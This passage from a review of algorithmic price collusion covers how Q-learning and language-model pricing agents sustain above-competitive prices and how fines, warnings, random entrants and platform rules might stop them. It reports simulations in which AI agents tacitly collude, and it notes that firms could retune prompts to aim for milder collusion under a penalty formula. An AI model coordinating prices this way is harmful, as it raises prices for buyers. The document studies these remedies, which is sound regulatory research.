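As noise increases, the sellers need longer price wars and earn less. Coordination collapses only when a real price cut barely changes the chance of an alarm. Below that level of noise, neither seller cheats, so false alarms trigger every price war, and both sellers know it. They still have to carry out the price wars, because cutting prices would be profitable if they ignored alarms.

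Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that firms would set up such a complicated scheme by explicit agreement, but Q-learning programs found something similar without one. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the team that ran the 2020 simulations, describes an experiment in which two programs chose output. The price was 290 minus their combined output when demand was low and 310 minus their combined output when it was high, so a price of 140 could mean a combined output of either 150 or 170. Each program knew only the last price, and about a third of the possible prices left its rival's output uncertain.

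| Range of demand | Profit gain when programs see each other's output | Profit gain when they see only the price |
|---|---|---|
| 290 or 310 | 80% | 76% |
| Five levels from 250 to 350 | 84% | 72% |

This comparison slightly understates the effect of noise. Without demand swings, programs that saw only the price did better than those that saw output (90% against 84%), perhaps because their tables were smaller and easier to learn. Allowing for this, the team estimates that noise lowers performance by about 9 percentage points with small swings. The same calculation gives about 18 points with large ones.

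The programs produced more after a low price, even when weak demand had caused the low price. They had a memory of only one round, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. Instead, they cut output a little each round, which raised the price and led them to cut again, until output was back at its usual level.

All these programs learned under the noise from the start, so the study shows that coordination can develop despite it. It does not test what happens when noise begins after programs have learned to coordinate. The team also gave trained programs new rivals, with exploration off and the noise unchanged. The programs' profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%, then rose above 60% within a few thousand rounds.

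Noise might disrupt coordination more if each seller received different errors. Green and Porter assume that all firms observe the same price, so they all know when a price war begins and ends. The programs in the study by Calzolari and colleagues also observed the same price. In the study by Conjeaud and colleagues, programs that knew only average prices and updated separately had no such shared signal, and they hardly learned to punish. A regulator that adds noise should therefore give each seller separate errors, although no experiment discussed here isolates the effect of doing so.

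Pricing algorithms may keep earning high profits even when noise prevents them from punishing each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied trading programs in a simulated financial market. When noise was low and many investors paid little attention to information, the programs colluded through price triggers. Under other conditions, they still earned profits above the competitive level because of a bias in how they learned.

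### A required share of random prices

A rule could require sellers to pick a fixed share of their prices at random. Conjeaud and colleagues tested pricing programs without memory that did this permanently, from the start of their learning. As the random share rose, the profit gain first fell because the programs were less able to settle at high prices together. It then rose again because random prices are often high.

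The proofs by Douglas and colleagues and by Wu and Zeevi also support using steady, independent randomness rather than exploration that fades. Slow-fading exploration mostly helped the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues collude, including when observation was noisy. A permanent randomness requirement might work better because the disturbance never stops.

Mandated randomness could have a large immediate effect on programs that punish price cuts. If each of two sellers picks a random price in 10% of rounds, at least one of them does so in about one round in five. The trained programs of Calvano and colleagues needed five to seven rounds to return to their usual prices after a forced cut, so they would rarely reach those prices. Once they adapted to the randomness, they might respond less to a single odd price, and prices could recover. Conjeaud and colleagues did not test a permanent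 share of random prices on programs that remember past prices.

The rule would have to specify which prices sellers may draw. The random seller in the example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues would satisfy any simple requirement to price randomly, yet it raised prices far above the competitive level. Sellers would also need to draw their random numbers independently, because prices that move together can rise even without retaliation. A modest requirement might have no effect, since competing firms may already explore more than would maximize their combined profit.

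The rule's cost to buyers depends on how sellers would have priced without it. Suppose two sellers in the simulated market charge the competitive price but choose among all 15 prices at random a tenth of the time. By calculation, buyers lose about 2% of their surplus, compared with 54% under monopoly pricing. That loss is small relative to the gain from breaking up collusion, but buyers get nothing in return if the market was already competitive. Buyers who can't easily switch sellers lose more, because random prices average 1.70, while the competitive price is 1.473.

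A regulator can't tell from a price alone whether a program chose it at random. The records that Hartline and colleagues require for their audit would help, because they include the probability of each price. The regulator could also send each seller secret random numbers and later check whether the seller's prices followed them. Public random numbers would be easier to check, but rivals could then tell which price cuts were random and punish only the deliberate ones.

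### Paying a seller to undercut

Gal proposes that a regulator break up coordination by paying a seller to run a "disruptive algorithm" that charges low prices for a time. This is more like a determined price cutter entering the market than like random pricing, although the regulator could keep rivals from knowing when the payments will end. A regulator has nothing to sell, so it would have to recruit an existing supplier, perhaps through an auction. Each supplier has a reason to accept, because if it refuses and a rival accepts, it loses customers to that rival and gets no payment.

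In the two-seller market, suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one accepts payment to charge 1.473. At first, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.368 because it takes many of its rival's customers. The rival's profit falls to 0.118, but the rival can nearly double that by also cutting its price to 1.473. Both sellers then earn 0.223, and the paid seller needs about 0.115 a round to make up for its lost monopoly profit. Buyers gain about 0.39 a round, more than three times that payment.

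In a real market, the rival may not follow the paid seller's price cut. Gal says the paid seller needs enough capacity to take its rivals' customers, or must at least hide a shortage of capacity from them. The products must also be similar and stay on the market long enough for the seller to expand. Otherwise rivals can keep their prices high and serve the customers who remain. Subsidised low prices could also discourage firms from entering the market or investing in it. Gal recommends simulating the effects first and giving sellers a chance to lower their prices voluntarily.

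No experiment has trained pricing programs against a seller paid to undercut them, either from the start or after the programs had learned to coordinate. Gal cites the German finding that petrol margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software, but the stations without software were ordinary competitors that were not paid to undercut anyone. Calvano and colleagues ran a somewhat closer test, in which a seller entered and left the market at random. This lowered profits but did not end coordination.

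The regulator could easily check compliance, because it would have to monitor only one seller's prices and confirm that the seller supplies customers at those prices. Ending the payments would be harder, because the seller could then earn more by helping to restore high prices. Its rivals' programs may also relearn quickly, as trained programs did when Calvano and colleagues gave them new rivals. Buyers may have to keep paying for the disruption unless the paid seller has expanded enough to keep its prices low without help.

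## Can penalties, warnings or platform rules change what algorithms learn?

A regulator that pays one seller to undercut the others makes high prices less profitable, but perhaps only while the payments last. The regulator could instead charge every seller for high prices, or a marketplace could steer buyers towards cheaper sellers. In simulations, researchers have tested both of these alternatives on learning programs and a written warning on language models.

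### How a fine reaches the program

A Q-learning program adjusts its prices based on the profit figure it receives. If a court fines the firm and the firm pays but does nothing else, that figure and the prices stay the same. The fine can change prices only if the firm subtracts it from the profit figure, or if managers retune or replace the software in response.

Beneke and Mackenrodt, in *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion*, expect software that learns from rewards to be particularly sensitive to fines once its designer includes them in the reward. They also like that fines let the firm, rather than the authority, work out how to write the code. Some vendors advertise that their software avoids price wars, and fines would discourage them from designing it that way.

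Fines for price fixing are rare. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) cites an estimate that a price-fixing cartel has about a 15% chance of being indicted in any year. For an algorithm that changes its price every ten minutes, that is about one indictment per 320,000 price changes. If the firm entered the whole fine as a loss in a single round, the algorithm would lower its estimate of the payoff from the price it charged in that round, but not from other high prices. It would learn more from a small charge in every round that reflected the expected fine.

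### Fixed fines and damages

Even a regular charge must vary with the price to change which prices a program learns to prefer. Suppose a program pays 0.05 in every round, whatever price it sets. With a discount factor of 0.95, every long-run value in its table falls by 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 1, so the ranking of the prices stays the same.

The table shows how different charges would affect two sellers pricing at 1.925 in the simulated market, if any price cut led to permanent competition. The overcharge is the amount by which a price exceeds 1.473, multiplied by sales. The figures are calculations, not simulation results.

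| Charge in each round | Gain from undercutting | Later loss per round | Discount factor needed to deter a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 at any price | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 at any price above 1.473 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.53 |
| Half the overcharge | 0.098 | 0.032 | 0.75 |

A charge on the overcharge discourages high prices in two ways. It takes more from a seller pricing at 1.925 than from one that cuts its price to 1.662, and it leaves the sellers less profit to lose in a price war. Programs with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain the high price, but they would earn much less from it.

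Harrington analyses the same distinction for an ordinary cartel, whose members meet to fix prices and know that they may be caught. In his model, buyers become suspicious when prices change a lot, so the cartel raises its price gradually. If caught, it pays a fixed fine plus damages that accumulate with the overcharge. In the long run, it settles at the price where

extra profit from a slightly higher price = k × extra overcharge

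Here k is the expected cost, in today's money, of each unit of overcharge. It increases with the chance of detection, the multiple of the harm that courts award, and how long the evidence lasts. The fixed fine does not appear in the equation because, once the price has stopped moving, a slightly different price changes neither the fine nor the chance of paying it. If fixed fines are the only penalty, the cartel ends at the monopoly price, as it would without antitrust law. A large enough fine can still deter firms from forming a cartel, and a smaller one can slow the price rise.

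A fine's effect on prices depends on what makes buyers suspicious. If high prices also attract attention, even a fixed fine lowers the long-run price somewhat. Harrington doubts that buyers respond mainly to the price level. If they did, a cartel would start at its highest price and then lower it, but real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised prices over many periods.

Penalties can also backfire. Antitrust laws can make a cartel more stable and so allow it to charge more, according to the abstract of *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004). Neither paper models programs that learn by trial and error, so they are better evidence of how managers might retune software than of how the software would re-learn.

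### A warning, a charge and a new competitor

Garra tested a charge of this kind on language models and compared it with two other interventions. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed for 300 rounds in the two-seller market, using the prompts from the original language model experiment. Prompt P1 discourages unprofitable actions, and P2 mentions undercutting. Each combination of prompt and intervention had seven runs.

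In the warning treatment, the prompt also included a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. In the damages treatment, the agents received no warning, but the profit they saw was their actual profit minus an expected penalty. In the entrant treatment, a third seller set a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every round.

The third seller takes customers from the other two, which lowers their competitive price from 1.473 to 1.389 and their monopoly price from 1.925 to 1.563. For each treatment, the table uses that treatment's competitive price and the average prices over the last 50 rounds.

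| Intervention | Competitive price | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Runs above competitive price, P1 | Runs above competitive price, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.473 | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.473 | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.473 | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.389 | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

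With prompt P1, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge and the damages removed most of it. With prompt P2, prices were below the competitive level on average even without an intervention, so there was little to correct, and the warning was followed by slightly higher prices. Firms write their own prompts, so a regulator that relied on warnings would have to make sure firms left them in.

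The damages worked without the agents knowing about them. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had inferred a regulator existed. Under P1, the plans often mentioned keeping prices stable at around 1.47. The agents seem to have coordinated on the competitive price because higher prices were no longer profitable.

The penalty in each round was the chance of detection multiplied by a running total of past overcharges. Each round added 15% of the new overcharge to the total and removed 10% of the old total. The chance of detection started at 2% and rose when prices had just increased, or when the average price over 25 rounds was more than 20% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

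Under this formula, two sellers that always charged the monopoly price of 1.925 would each pay about 0.163 a round and keep 0.174, less than the 0.223 they would earn by competing. But if they both charged 1.65, they would each pay only 0.020 and keep 0.269. The formula therefore makes monopoly pricing less profitable than competing, but leaves milder collusion more profitable than both. Garra's agents did not learn this milder collusion within 300 rounds, but firms that knew the formula could retune their software to aim for it.

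The entrant had the strongest effect, although it was not an aggressive price cutter. A third competitor would lower prices in any market, which explains part of the fall, but the agents also went below the new competitive price. If both agents charged 1.325, each would earn about 0.124, compared with 0.139 at the competitive price. The entrant's narrow range of prices matters, since the random seller in the example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raised prices because it often charged close to the monopoly price.

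These results are exploratory and come from a single model. Garra tested for differences between the two prompts under each intervention, but not between the interventions themselves. Each intervention also began at or near the start of a run, well before prices settled around round 150, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would lower high prices that were already established. No one rewrote the prompts in response to the interventions. Without any intervention, the choice between P1 and P2 changed the average price by 0.33, which suggests how much a firm could shift prices by retuning its prompt.

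### A penalty inside the learning rule

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, propose putting a penalty into the Q-learning update itself. In a two-sided market, a platform charges two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and the value of joining depends on who else joins. Two platforms each set both prices, and the program learns from

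profit − ρ × (excess of its buyer price + excess of its seller price)

The excess is how far a price is above the two platforms' average, or zero if the price is below it. The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, pricing programs in markets with strong network effects reached profit gains above 70%. When users benefited from others in their own group, a penalty coefficient of about 0.2 reduced these gains to 30%, the level without network effects. When users benefited from the other group instead, the same reduction required a coefficient of about 0.3. Stronger penalties could push profits below the competitive level. The right coefficient also depends on how much users' tastes differ, how much weight the programs give to future profits and how attractive it is to join neither platform, so Chica and colleagues conclude that a regulator would have to fit the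 penalty to each market.

The formula has a weakness that the simulations may not reveal. If both platforms charge the same price, neither pays a penalty, however high that price is. The penalty applies to the platform with the higher price, so it discourages either one from raising its price first. The same calculation for the simulated two-seller market shows that the penalty can also keep prices below the competitive level. With a coefficient of 0.2, if both sellers charge 1.38, neither gains by raising its price alone, even though the competitive price is 1.473.

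Chica and colleagues report results for programs that learned with the penalty in place. Two programs that had already settled at the same high price would incur no penalty when it was introduced, and might never leave that price unless they kept exploring. The programs had a discount factor of only 0.05, so future retaliation hardly counted. The team interprets the programs' high prices as tacit collusion, but with so little weight on the future, those prices may instead have resulted from poor learning that the penalty corrected.

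A penalty that exists only in the software's code is harder to enforce than a charge in money. The firm earns more by removing it, so the regulator has to keep checking that it is still there. If the firm had to pay money for its overcharges, it would want its software to take the payments into account.

A regulator could have its own program learn how to intervene while the sellers' programs are learning, but this can make matters worse. Brero and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abada and Lambin of learning programs in electricity markets, in which a regulator used machine learning to counter collusion. The attempt failed, and welfare ended up lower than under the collusion it was meant to prevent.

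### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

A marketplace can change how much a seller earns at a given price without charging anyone, because it decides which products buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that reward price cuts with more exposure. An earlier working paper with the same title (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) gives more detail.

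The simplest rule is to show buyers only the cheapest products. This makes competition stronger but reduces choice, and whether buyers gain depends on how sellers respond. The table applies the theory to the two-seller market and gives buyers' surplus per buyer.

| Sellers' behaviour | Price, both shown | Surplus, both shown | Price, only the cheaper shown | Surplus, only the cheaper shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
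| They compete | 1.473 | 0.715 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| They fully collude | 1.925 | 0.327 | 1.802 | 0.291 |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost to be seen. Two colluding sellers charge the same price and let the platform choose between them at random, so each serves the market half the time. Their price falls a little, but not enough to make up for consumers having less choice. The rule makes collusion harder to sustain, because a seller that undercuts takes the whole market. But collusion between two sellers only requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, far below the usual 0.95.

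In simulations with Q-learning sellers, a platform rule that showed buyers only one product lowered prices by about 7%, from 1.682, but buyers' surplus also fell by about 7%. When the products were much closer substitutes, prices fell by 8% and surplus rose by 35%, because buyers lost little by seeing only one product. Johnson and colleagues also tested 10,000 combinations of the programs' learning rate and exploration, applying the rule to 70% of buyers. Surplus rose in 13% of the combinations when the products were more distinct and in 83% when they were closer substitutes. A platform would therefore need to know how similar the products are before using this rule, and even then the result could depend on the sellers' software.

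The more elaborate rule makes retaliation difficult. The cheapest seller becomes the only one that buyers see, and it keeps that position in the next round if it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose both sellers charge 1.802 and each earns 0.276 a round by sharing the market. One undercuts the other slightly, wins the position and then lowers its price to 1.30. With a margin of 0.30, its rival can take the position only by charging less than 1.00, which is below cost. Unless the rival sells at a loss, the seller that undercut it can keep earning 0.283 a round, more than it earned by colluding.

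Rivals might accept a temporary loss to punish a seller that undercuts them, so the proof in the working paper uses a margin so large that they could not overcome it even by charging zero. Collusion then fails however patient the sellers are. Prices also fell substantially in the simulations, and buyers' surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. According to the published article, rules of this kind prevent the programs from taking turns serving buyers and splitting the profits.

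The rule has drawbacks because it shows buyers only one seller and favors that seller over its rivals. According to the working paper, a simpler version, which gives one seller all future demand as long as it never raises its price, might perform badly if a more efficient competitor entered later. The platform must also want to lower prices. Johnson and colleagues find that lower prices can increase the platform's profits, but only under some ways of charging sellers.

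All these programs started learning from scratch under each rule, so the results show what sellers learn when a rule is in place from the start, not how quickly it would break up existing collusion.

### Rules that the platform learns

A platform can also use a learning program to write its rules. Brero and colleagues did this, scoring each rule only after Q-learning sellers had adapted to it.

The team first proved that some threshold rules bring buyers close to the best possible outcome. But a small change in costs can make these rules fail. For example, if a platform showed only sellers charging 1.05 or less and costs rose to 1.10, no seller could appear without making a loss. The program had to find rules that work about as well but tolerate such changes. The rules it learned did better for buyers than those Johnson and colleagues had designed by hand, and continued to work when sellers'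 costs changed.

In the basic version, the platform's program could train using the sellers' Q-tables, which a real marketplace couldn't see. It learned about as well without them, and when the sellers kept learning during scoring. This makes the method more realistic, but the platform would still have to try many rules and wait for sellers to adapt to each, which could take years with real sellers. If the platform trained its program in a simulation instead, the results would depend on how closely the simulated sellers resembled real ones, including any that retune their software in response to the rules.

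### What a regulator has to know

The interventions need very different amounts of information.

| Intervention | What the regulator or platform must know | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | That the firm includes it in the prompt | Leave most prices above the competitive level |
| Damages for overcharging | Competitive price and sales | Tax competitive sellers or exempt moderate collusion |
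| Penalty in the learning rule | Demand, users' alternatives and the programs' patience | Push profits below the competitive level or have little effect |
| Random entrant | Roughly the competitive price | Put little pressure on rivals, or drive them out |
| Showing only the cheapest | Prices, and how similar the products are | Reduce choice by more than the lower prices are worth |
| Protecting the seller that cuts its price | Prices, and a suitable margin | Fail to stop retaliation, or shield an inefficient seller |
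| Learned platform rule | Prices, demand and how sellers learn | Work only against the sellers used in training |

Damages, like audits, can go wrong when sellers' costs are uncertain. If the authority overestimates costs, sellers can collude moderately without penalty, as they can under a lenient audit. Underestimating costs hurts sellers that aren't colluding. For example, if costs in the two-seller market rise from 1 to 1.2 and the authority doesn't notice, the competitive price is 1.65, and each seller charging it would lose about a tenth of its profit under Garra's formula.

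Harrington finds that setting the benchmark low in order to be strict can lead a cartel that stays together to charge more. A lower benchmark increases the damages on every unit sold, and the cartel can reduce its bill by raising the price and selling fewer units. In the two-seller market, if damages cost the sellers half the overcharge, their best joint price is 1.82 with the correct benchmark of 1.473 and 1.84 with a benchmark of 1.35. If the authority uses the cost of 1 as the benchmark, the best joint price returns to 1.925, its level without damages, because damages then take the same share of profit at every price.

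Setting the right fine requires estimating both the competitive price and the chance of detection. Beneke and Mackenrodt think that authorities could use machine learning to better estimate the competitive price, but that the chance of detection would remain hard to estimate. They note that ordering a firm to sell part of its business doesn't require estimating the chance of detection. Platform rules require neither estimate, since a marketplace already has every seller's price, but they can't reach sellers such as petrol stations that don't need a marketplace to find customers.
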